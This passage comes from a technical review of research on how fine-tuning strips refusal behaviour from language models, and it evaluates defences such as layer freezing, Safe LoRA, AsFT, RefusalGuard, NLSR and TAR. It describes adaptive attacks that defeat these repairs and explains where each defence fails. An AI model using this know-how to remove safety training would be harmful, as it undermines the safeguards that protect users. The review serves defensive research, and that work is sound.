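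In another test, Ponkshe and colleagues trained models on data that was 20% harmful and removed the candidate directions from the update. Harmfulness fell, but so did mathematical ability. They also measured how much the main directions of different updates overlapped, on a scale from 0 (subspaces at right angles) to 1 (identical subspaces). In the chat models, the harmful update overlapped most with the mathematics update, not with the original chat training.

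These results are good evidence that the largest changes made in post-training aren't specific to safety. They don't rule out a smaller safety-specific change, because comparing base and chat models again mixes the effects of safety training with those of the rest of post-training. Ponkshe and colleagues also tried fine-tuning base models only on safe answers, but that training teaches them to hold a conversation too.

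Their results for activations show even less about whether safety is separable. Harmful and harmless prompts produced activations in overlapping subspaces, but two groups can span the same subspace and still be easy to tell apart. If harmless prompts give (10, 3) and (12, 3) and harmful ones give (10, −3) and (12, −3), both groups span the whole plane, so the overlap is 1, but the sign of the second number separates them perfectly.

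### Curvature and moving targets

Even if safety did have its own subspace, later updates could drift into it, as *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, by Springer and colleagues, proposes. The paper derives how fast this could happen. For a small weight change Δθ, the loss of safety is approximately

½ ΔθᵀFΔθ,

where F is the Fisher matrix for safe responses. Its largest eigenvectors are the directions in which small changes do the most harm. If g is the gradient of the fine-tuning loss, then after a short training time t the weights have moved by

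−tg + (t²/2)(∇g)g + …

The first term does not reduce safety if g is at right angles to the sensitive directions. The second term describes how the gradient changes direction as the weights move, and it can point towards the sensitive directions. If it does, movement along those directions grows as t². The loss of safety depends on the square of that movement, so it grows as t⁴, and doubling the training time multiplies the loss by 16.

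The proof applies only to early training and assumes that the gradient turns towards the sensitive directions. The experiments showed that F has a few dominant directions, as the theory requires, and measured how far finished updates had moved along them, but didn't test the fourth-power law. With full fine-tuning, this distance was greater for harmful data and bad advice than for most benign data, but with LoRA there was no clear relationship.

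Fine-tuning did not always reduce safety in Springer and colleagues' experiments, although they describe the loss as unavoidable. Llama-3.2-3B had a harmfulness score of 1.11 on a scale from 1 to 5 before LoRA training on 100 mathematics problems, and 1.10 afterwards. Their theory is better read as describing one way harmless data could damage the safety mechanism. It also implies that the sensitive directions can change during training, so a list made beforehand may become outdated.

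### Directions that differ between models

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Skin-Deep*, a separate study from the layer-freezing one, compared refusal directions across models. One of their methods, contrastive PCA, finds the direction v of length one that maximises

vᵀ(Σ_chat − αΣ_base)v,

where the two Σ matrices describe how each model's activations vary over the same prompts, and α is a constant that penalises variation already present in the base model. The researchers also tried the leading direction from ordinary PCA, which uses the chat model alone, and the difference of averages that Arditi and colleagues used.

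They removed each direction at one layer in six chat models, and refusal clearly fell in four. The ordinary PCA direction worked best in Llama-3.1-8B, while the difference of averages worked best in Qwen-2.5-7B and SOLAR-10.7B. In an older Mistral model, removing any of the three lowered refusal. Removing random directions had little effect in any model. These results don't contradict those of Arditi and colleagues, who removed their direction at every layer, a much stronger intervention. Across eight chat models, some of them also in the first group, the layer that best separated harmful from harmless prompts ranged from the second of 32 to the last.

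The *Skin-Deep* study also proposes a fragility score. For each layer, it multiplies the separation between harmful and harmless prompts by the layer's relative depth and by 1 − |cos|, where cos is the cosine between the contrastive direction and the difference of averages. The score is the sum of these products. Among the models that were safe to begin with, Gemma-2-9B had the lowest score. After training on 200 harmless examples, it complied with 68% of harmful prompts on average, while the others complied with all of them. However, Gemma had reached 100% with some smaller training sets, so the evidence for the score is limited to one model at one training-set size.

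Two models can represent refusal in corresponding ways even if their raw refusal directions and most informative layers differ, so some of the differences between models may be only differences in coordinates. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) reports that a refusal direction from a transformer also controlled refusal in a Mamba model, which uses a running state in place of attention, once the direction was mapped into the Mamba model's activations.

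### Finding a behaviour and changing it

All these searches assume that finding where a behaviour occurs tells researchers where to change it. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption on 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, reproduces correctly. They located each fact by causal tracing, a form of activation patching. They added noise to the subject of a sentence such as "Paris is located in", restored the clean activations at a few layers and measured how much of the correct answer's probability returned.

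To test whether edits work best at the layers with the strongest tracing effects, they then used a method called ROME to replace each fact by editing a single MLP layer. At layer 6, ROME's default, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative, at −0.13. Across the layers tested, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8%.

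ROME succeeded so often at most layers that tracing had little variation in success to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact, and tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation. They suggest that an edit at one layer can override information that accumulates at others: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

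Refusals may work differently from facts, but the frozen-layer experiments on Llama showed much the same thing. Fine-tuning could remove refusal by changing only the upper layers, even though it didn't need to rely on them when every layer was free to change. Knowing exactly where refusal normally happens may therefore be of little help in working out where an attacker can remove it.

### New routes and dormant ones

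The alternative-pathway hypothesis is harder to test if refusal has no single location. The set that researchers freeze may be one of several they could have chosen, or only part of a larger mechanism. Freezing one of the circuits that Yu and colleagues found would leave more than half of another free to change, so the list of frozen components would again be incomplete.

Redundancy also makes it harder to show that the route is new. An attack may instead strengthen a dormant route that already exists but is normally too weak to determine the answer. None of the tests tabulated earlier would distinguish a strengthened route from a new one.

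Amplifying a route before fine-tuning could show whether it already exists in a dormant form or would have to be created. In the toy model, the original refusal score for a harmful request is r = 4 and the compliance score is c = 1 + v, where v is the route's contribution. If v is 0, multiplying it by ten leaves c at 1. If a dormant route gives v = 0.5, multiplying it by ten raises c from 1.5 to 6, which is above r, so the model complies without any training.

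On a real model, researchers would first use stitching to find a small set of components through which fine-tuning produces compliance. They would then amplify the activity of those components in the original model, without changing what they respond to. Lee, Bai and colleagues did something similar when they amplified the toxic neurons in GPT-2. If the original model began to answer harmful requests, and amplifying random components had no such effect, the route probably existed before fine-tuning. To rule out a general tendency to comply, the model would also have to keep refusing requests that it refuses for reasons unrelated to harm.

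Whether a route is new or was dormant would be a matter of degree, since few components in a trained network have exactly zero effect on compliance. It makes sense to call a route dormant if its effect only has to double, but less so if it has to grow a thousandfold, which would make the route close to new.

Another test is to measure how much training it takes to bring a behaviour back. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026) describes a suitable design for other kinds of misbehaviour. The researchers suppress a behaviour they had trained into a model, retrain the model on the original data and measure the behaviour at several points, in one case ranging from 500 to 12,000 examples. They also retrain on benign reasoning data, which can't teach the behaviour directly.

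For refusal, the comparison would need two models with equally strong safety training, one built from an ordinary base model and the other from a base model that had never learned to answer harmful requests. If the ordinary model began to comply after fine-tuning on far fewer harmful examples than the other, fine-tuning was probably reopening an existing route. If both needed about the same number, the ordinary model's earlier route gave it no measurable advantage. Both models would also need equal knowledge of the harmful subjects, because otherwise one might need more examples just to learn the facts.

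## What the evidence means for defences that protect chosen parameters

Training on harmful examples directly rewards a model for complying, so gradient descent will tend to find any way to comply that a defence leaves open. A customer's ordinary data doesn't reward compliance in this way, and refusal weakens as a side effect of learning something else. Blocking changes to the parameters through which this usually happens may be enough to prevent it. A defence that protects chosen parameters can therefore be useful against accidental loss of refusal, even if refusal has no single location and a determined attacker could get around the defence.

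### Who controls the training

*Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024) separates attackers by their access to the model. Some can only send data to a fine-tuning service. The company that runs the service keeps the weights and chooses the training method, so it can freeze layers, limit the updates or repair the model afterwards. Other attackers have the weights, because the developer released them or someone stole them, and can skip those steps. Most of the defences below therefore protect only models that stay on a company's servers.

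The paper also defines what a successful defence needs. A defence provides strong resistance if the model's harmfulness never exceeds the highest level the defender will accept, however many steps of harmful fine-tuning the attacker runs. Resistance is weak if harmfulness stays within that limit only until the attacker has used a certain training budget. The defence should also preserve the model's general abilities, work against harmful data the defender has never seen and, ideally, still let customers train the model for harmless tasks. By these definitions, layer freezing gave Llama weak resistance that held only for a tiny training budget, since it failed between 10 and 25 harmful examples.

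Weak resistance to fine-tuning is less useful when training is cheap. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) points out that even if a model resists thousands of fine-tuning steps, the attack may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. With open weights, one successful attack is also enough to make an unprotected version available to others, because the attacker can share the resulting model.

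Accidental harm is easier to defend against. In Lee and colleagues' mixed-data experiments on Llama, the layer freeze both preserved refusals and reduced harmful answers. With 5% harmful data, a judge rated 78 to 94% of responses to harmful prompts unsafe without the freeze and 8 to 16% with it. With 15% harmful data, the judge rated 82 to 98% unsafe without the freeze and 42 to 66% with it.

### Limiting the direction of the update

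A provider can also let every layer change but restrict how it changes. Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, do this after training is over. For each weight matrix, they subtract the base model's weights from the chat model's, V = W_chat − W_base, and treat the result as a record of the model's safety training. They then project the customer's LoRA update ΔW onto the directions in V:

P = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ, and ΔW_projected = PΔW.

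The projected update replaces the original one only where the cosine similarity between the two is below a threshold. Suppose an update is (3, 4) and V covers only the first coordinate. Projection gives (3, 0), which has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the original. The provider would use (3, 0) if the threshold were 0.7 and keep (3, 4) if it were 0.5.

Hsu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, applied the projection, and had GPT-4 rate the model's answers to harmful prompts from 1 (safest) to 5. They report an average of 1.18, close to the safest possible score. They got the best trade-off between safety and usefulness by projecting about 11% of the layers in Llama-2 and up to 35% in Llama-3-8B.

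However, some of the protection may come from undoing most of the fine-tuning in the affected layers, rather than from picking out safe directions. If V is a square matrix of full rank, P is the identity matrix and the projection changes nothing. Hsu and colleagues also propose a faster version, VVᵀ/‖V‖, which gave a slightly better harmfulness score of 1.06. This isn't a true projection, because it rescales each direction by an amount that depends on the size of V. For example, if V is a diagonal matrix with entries 0.2 and 0.1, the exact formula leaves the update (3, 4) unchanged, while the faster one shrinks it to about (0.54, 0.18), a ninth of its original length.

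The method also assumes that the difference between a base model and its chat version represents safety. *CSULoRA* (2026), which describes a related repair, warns that this difference is only a proxy and may be noisy, incomplete or mixed with other things the model learned. Experiments by Ponkshe and colleagues support this warning, because the largest directions of change in post-training contained about as much of a mathematics update as of a harmful one.

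Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, use the same difference but apply the constraint during training. (They are not the group that re-examined toxicity in GPT-2.) Their method adds a penalty for movement at right angles to the alignment direction:

loss = task loss + λ‖(I − P)ΔW‖².

Llama-2-7B-Chat was trained on 1,000 examples to classify news articles, with varying shares of harmful data. The table shows the percentage of harmful prompts that the model answered unsafely.

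| Harmful share of training data | Ordinary fine-tuning | Safe LoRA | AsFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 | 2.4 | 1.6 |
| 5% | 16.4 | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 10% | 17.6 | 5.6 | 4.0 |
| 15% | 24.4 | 4.2 | 6.8 |
| 20% | 46.8 | 20.0 | 6.0 |

Both defences helped a lot. AsFT's lead over Safe LoRA comes almost entirely from the last row. AsFT also kept the classifier slightly more accurate, at 83.8% on average against 81.0%. On Llama-3-8B with 10% harmful data, 73.6% of answers were unsafe after ordinary fine-tuning, 26.4% with Safe LoRA and 15.2% with AsFT.

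Yang and colleagues argue that safety lies in a "narrow safety basin", where a model can move a long way along the alignment direction and stay safe, but only a little way across it. Part of their evidence is that harmful updates are almost exactly at right angles to the alignment direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0006. But random directions are also nearly at right angles to it, with a similarity of only 0.0085, and the earlier work the paper builds on found that models stay safe under moderate random changes. So being at right angles to the alignment direction can't be what makes an update harmful.

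A simpler explanation is that the penalty slows down training in general. If the alignment direction is one among millions, nearly every possible update lies at right angles to it, so the penalty falls on almost the whole update. This would also explain why penalising movement along the alignment direction did not improve safety in the paper's comparison, since that penalty leaves nearly all other movement unrestricted. A penalty of the same strength on the whole update, whatever its direction, would test this explanation. The closest baseline in the paper is Lisa, which keeps the weights near an earlier checkpoint. Lisa did worse than AsFT, but it also differs in other ways.

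A variant of AsFT for models without a public base version blocks only directions learned from harmful data. It cut unsafe answers from 14.8% to 9.0% on average across training sets of 500 to 2,500 examples, while AsFT's full penalty cut them to 3.2%. Blocking known harmful directions evidently leaves other harmful directions available, as one would expect if a model can lose refusal in many ways.

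Neither evaluation included an attacker who tried to remove refusal while satisfying the constraint. The attacks consisted of harmful examples in the training data. Yang and colleagues raised the harmful share to 60% and tried two kinds of jailbreak prompt, but neither variation tests the constraint against such an attacker.

### Protecting refusal directions and restoring neurons

*RefusalGuard* makes a more specific assumption about location, which is that the four directions of a refusal cone carry the safety mechanism at each protected layer. The method edits hidden states through representation fine-tuning. If an edit changes the state from h to h′, and B holds the refusal directions, the training loss becomes

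task loss + λ × average of ‖BBᵀ(h′ − h)‖².

Edits at right angles to the refusal directions cost nothing extra, so the customer's task can use them freely.

After training on ten harmful examples, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B had attack success rates of 1 to 3% with RefusalGuard and 68 to 75% with ordinary LoRA. The penalty may not account for all of this difference, because RefusalGuard also edits hidden states instead of weights. The drift experiment described earlier is a fairer test of the penalty, because it edited hidden states both with and without the penalty. The penalty still prevented most of the increase in harmful answers.

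The near-perfect scores may also overstate how well the defence works. A column labelled "%H5" in the same results appears to give the share of answers with the worst harmfulness rating. The figure is 21 to 35% with RefusalGuard, in runs where the refusal rate was at least 97%. If that reading is right, many answers contained a refusal and then gave harmful help, as Tian and colleagues found in their coding model.

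RefusalGuard also made the models less useful. Llama answered 67% of school mathematics problems correctly with RefusalGuard and 76% with LoRA, and Gemma's score fell by about ten points. The penalty doesn't apply to directions outside the cone, so the defence would be easy to evade if refusal can fail through them. Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples tests how fragile refusal is, but it doesn't test the defence against an attacker who knows the protected directions and so has good reason to look for others.

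Yi, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLSR*, repair the model after training by putting safety-critical weights back. Their approach needs a model whose safety training takes the form of LoRA weights, which limits its use with ordinary chat models. They start with two versions of those weights, W₀ from supervised fine-tuning and W_a from later preference training, and continue in the same direction to get a safer reference model:

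W_ref = W_a + β(W_a − W₀), with β = 0.9.

If preference training moved a weight from 1.0 to 1.2, for example, its reference value would be 1.38. The defence then picks the 20% of entries in each LoRA matrix that matter most for safe answers and compares them with the same entries in the customer's model. It is most likely to restore the reference values in the layers that have changed most.

The researchers tested this on a Llama-3-8B model fine-tuned to classify film reviews, with 1 to 30% harmful examples in the data. On average, the share of harmful answers fell from 61.1% to 22.8%, and the classifier lost no accuracy. That is a large improvement, but the model still answered more than a fifth of harmful prompts, so it is not safe.

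Yi and colleagues also tested restoring random entries, a control missing from the experiments on freezing individual weights. With 5% harmful data, the unrepaired model gave harmful answers to 56.6% of prompts. Restoring random entries lowered this to 46.1%, and restoring the chosen ones lowered it to 20.4%. The choice of weights clearly mattered, but random entries gave more than a quarter of the benefit. Yu and colleagues found a similar result when they compared training refusal into circuits with training it into random rows.

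This repair uses a reference model that is safer than the one the customer started with, so "restoring" isn't quite the right word for it. In a comparison on news classification, 29.9% of the repaired model's answers were harmful with the amplified reference, compared with 44.4% without amplification. Much of the benefit therefore comes from adding safety, so we can infer little from it about whether fine-tuning had damaged the entries that the method replaces. Updating layers 8 to 11 gave the largest safety gain, which fits the weight transplants by Zong and colleagues, but it also badly reduced accuracy on the customer's task.

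Yi and colleagues varied the amount of harmful data, the customer's task, the model and the safety training, but didn't test an attacker who knew about the repair. In their film-review experiments, Safe LoRA lowered the share of harmful answers only from 61.1% to 53.1%, whereas in the *AsFT* results for Llama-2 in the table above, it prevented most of them. The two studies used different models, safety training and harmful data. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, found the same problem in the published tests of Safe LoRA and a similar method, SaLoRA. Those tests used different layers, training settings, harmful questions and judges. A single figure for how well any of these defences works would therefore be misleading.

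### A repair that depended on the attack

Lee and colleagues tested what happens to a repair when the attack changes. A LoRA update of rank 16 is a sum of at most 16 simple parts,

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σ₁₆u₁₆v₁₆ᵀ,

where the singular values σ run from largest to smallest and give the size of each part. The repair deletes the first two terms from every matrix. It needs no knowledge of where refusal is in the original model, but it assumes that harmful fine-tuning puts its effect on refusal into the largest parts of the update.

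This worked well at first. After harmful fine-tuning of four models, deleting the top two parts restored refusal rates to 76–100%, and the models still rarely refused harmless prompts. Deleting two random parts never raised refusal above 26%. But this control is weaker than it looks, because the top two parts usually contain more than half of the update's squared size, so deleting them removes far more of the update than deleting two random parts does.

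All those attacks had trained only the attention matrices, for three passes through the data. When Lee and colleagues trained Llama's MLP matrices too, the repaired model's refusal rate fell from 99% to 74% of the original model's. With eight passes instead of three, it fell to 35%. Neither change was designed to defeat the repair, and a customer might easily make both. When an attacker did train the model to defeat the repair, the repaired model refused nothing and gave unsafe answers to at least 94% of harmful prompts.

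A provider could accept a repair that sometimes fails if it were warned of the failures. Lee and colleagues built a detector from the singular values of the update and calibrated it on 75 harmless fine-tunes of Llama, with a false-alarm rate of about 5%. It flagged only 3 of the 14 cases in which the repair failed. All three came from the attack that had defeated the repair, while ten of the eleven misses were ordinary harmful fine-tunes whose scores looked just like those of harmless ones.

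They also tested a version of Safe LoRA's projection against the same attacks on Llama. As a control, they shrank each update to the size it would have had after the projection, but kept its direction unchanged. The table shows the percentage of harmful prompts the model refused after each repair.

| Repair | Ordinary attack, attention and MLP | Ordinary attack, attention only | Attack that defeated the top-two repair |
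|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0–2 |
| Projection, similarity threshold 0.5 | 0–4 | 0 | 2–6 |
| Projection of every update | 88–96 | 80–94 | 94–98 |
| Equal shrinkage | 48–78 | 28–70 | 94–98 |

The projection did better than shrinkage against ordinary attacks, so the difference between base and chat weights contains something relevant to refusal. Shrinkage did just as well against the adaptive attack, so the choice of direction added nothing there. That attack was designed to beat a different repair, so its failure here doesn't mean the projection would withstand an attacker who knew about it.

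The strong results also required projecting every update, which left only 8 to 17% of the update's size. With a threshold of 0.5, which replaces fewer updates, refusal hardly recovered. These runs used only harmful data, so they can't show how much of a customer's legitimate training would remain. In separate tests of the singular-direction repair on mixed data, the model kept 98% of its improvement at predicting the reference answers, but only 28% of the improvement in how closely its own answers matched them.

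### Five checks for a defence based on localisation

Lee and colleagues conclude that finding where refusal can be recovered doesn't establish where anyone can defend it. They propose five checks:

- Tell the attacker about the defence. Both layer freezing and the top-two repair failed this test, with refusal at or near zero.
- Report the range over which the defence works. For the freeze on Llama, a result at five harmful examples or at a hundred would be misleading by itself.
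- Measure refusals of harmless prompts. Without this check, adding the refusal direction back to Qwen would have looked like a complete repair.
- Compare the defence with a matched control, such as shrinking the update by the same amount or freezing the same number of layers elsewhere.
- Give the defender something to observe that shows when the defence has failed. The detector for the top-two repair didn't do this reliably.

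The checks take little compute compared with training a model, and they would resolve much of the uncertainty about the four published defences. NLSR already has a useful random control, and AsFT has results over a wide range of harmful data. The largest gap is in the first check. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* had already recommended in 2024 that researchers test adaptive attacks and disclose the conditions that break a defence.

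A defence could pass all five tests without settling whether fine-tuning creates new pathways. RefusalGuard might work because it keeps the old refusal signal strong enough to outweigh any signal to comply, or because its penalty happens to block a new pathway that uses the same directions. A provider may not care which is true, but the difference matters for predicting failure, because a penalty that only maintains the old signal would not protect against a stronger signal to comply from elsewhere.

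### Defences that don't choose a location

Some developers try to make the whole model hard to retrain before they release it. This is the only kind of defence discussed here that could still work after an attacker has downloaded the weights. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced the best-known version, TAR, which simulates fine-tuning attacks during safety training and adjusts the model so that harmful training keeps making little progress. The researchers tested TAR against 26 attacks on its biosecurity safeguards and 24 each on chemical security and cybersecurity. It withstood many attacks that removed earlier safeguards. But protection varied when the attacker used parameter-efficient methods such as LoRA, or some learning rates that TAR's training hadn't included.

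That weakness is similar to the one in location-based defences. TAR depends on which attacks its developers thought to simulate, rather than on safety being in particular weights. An attack they didn't simulate may therefore use a route that training left open.

Representation noising, another method from 2024, is meant to remove the information a model could use to relearn harmful answers. Lee and colleagues describe it as acting on harmful representations across all layers, so an attacker shouldn't be able to avoid it by training a different part of the network. Safety training seems to preserve much of the capability it suppresses. Constraints on fine-tuning don't address this problem, but representation noising would if it worked fully.

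More recent evaluations cast doubt on how long such protection lasts. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) cites 2025 work in which small variations on known fine-tuning attacks got past TAR. From its own tests, which also cover representation noising, it concludes that simple attacks remain effective against defences of this kind. It attributes part of the problem to the assumption that an attacker must use fine-tuning to introduce harmful capabilities. The comparisons of models before and after safety training suggest why this assumption is risky. If a model already has a route to harmful answers, making it hard to train a new one leaves the existing route in place.

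These methods are still difficult to rank. *TamperBench* (2026) describes a crisis of reproducible and realistic evaluation, with studies using different attacks, threat models and measures. It offers a common test bed of nine attacks on 21 open-weight models. Developers rarely publish such tests. According to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, OpenAI's gpt-oss is the only frontier open-weight model with any known report of adversarial fine-tuning tests before release.

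### Gentler training

Providers may be able to avoid much of the loss of safety from benign fine-tuning by training more carefully. Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, argue that poor training settings often cause this loss, which others treat as inevitable. They fine-tuned Llama models on harmless data and cut unsafe responses from 16% to about 5% by choosing a better learning rate, batch size and number of gradient steps. They measured unsafe responses by matching refusal phrases, and performance on the task did not drop. They also propose keeping a running average of the weights during training, which changes more slowly than the latest weights and so stays closer to the original model.

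Guo and colleagues tested LoRA and sharpness-aware training on harmless Alpaca data. Sharpness-aware training looks for weights whose loss stays low even after a small change in the worst direction:

minimise over θ the largest value of L(θ + ε), with ε no larger than a set radius.

They used an adaptive version, ASAM, which allows larger changes to larger weights. The table shows attack success rates, in percent, after 100 and 5,000 examples.

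| Starting model | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | ASAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 75.4, then 71.2 | 2.4, then 44.8 | 63.3, then 68.5 |
| Same model with 10,000 extra safety examples | 59.6, then 67.6 | 11.0, then 31.2 | 42.1, then 49.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 63.6, then 57.9 | 4.5, then 9.1 | 32.7, then 60.3 |

Guo and colleagues conclude that both methods delay the loss of safety but can't prevent it as training data accumulates. This is true of Llama, where LoRA's protection was largely gone by 5,000 examples. The conclusion is less convincing for Qwen, where the rate under LoRA rose only from 4.5% to 9.1%. ASAM gave the standard Llama little protection even at 100 examples.

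Full fine-tuning was also unusually destructive in these experiments. After 5,000 examples, Llama's score on MMLU had fallen to 28%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four answers. No sensible provider would sell that model, so the comparison partly supports Kim and colleagues' view that bad settings are to blame. A better test would be to choose the settings that teach the customer's task best, then measure safety.

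Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models with LoRA. Harmful answers generally increased in the first one or two passes through the data and then decreased. By the final pass, when accuracy on the customer's task was usually highest, both 8-billion-parameter models were about as safe as before fine-tuning. This suggests that some studies measure a loss of safety that longer training would have reduced, although the pattern could differ with other data.

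Their work also exposed a measurement error that could make a defence look better or worse than it is. Models trained on multiple-choice questions sometimes answered harmful prompts with a single letter. The automated judge called many of these replies unsafe, though a single letter can't help anyone commit a crime. A defence might therefore appear to restore safety just by keeping the model writing in sentences.

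Gentler training, like freezing parameters, offers limited protection against someone who wants the model to comply. Most of the successful attacks by Lee and colleagues used LoRA.

### The case for partial protection

Protecting chosen parameters can still be useful. A provider that fine-tunes models for thousands of customers will receive far more careless datasets than clever attacks, so a defence that prevents most accidental damage is worth having even if an expert could defeat it. The layer freeze at 5% harmful data and Li and Kim's freeze on harmless data both gave at least some protection against accidental damage.

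Partial protection can also help other safeguards. If freezing parameters forces an attacker to use 15 harmful examples in a hundred instead of five, a filter that inspects the data has more of them to catch. The provider can test each model after training and refuse to release one that has lost its refusals. It can also add safety examples at the end of training, as long as it checks that the model hasn't started refusing harmless requests. Guo and colleagues found this effective after benign fine-tuning. Someone attacking the service would have to get past all of these steps with limited information about them.

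However, the combination needs its own adaptive test, because several weak defences may share a flaw, such as a list of refusal phrases that misses harmful answers. The attack that beat the top-two repair on Llama also shows how completely a defence can fail once an attacker trains against it.

The argument for partial protection is much weaker for open weights. Freezing, penalties and repairs can still help a user who wants to keep a model safe while adapting it, and developers could make them the default in fine-tuning software. But they don't hinder someone who wants to remove the model's refusals. A developer deciding whether to release a model's weights should therefore assume that attackers can remove its refusals, and judge the risk by what the model could do without them.
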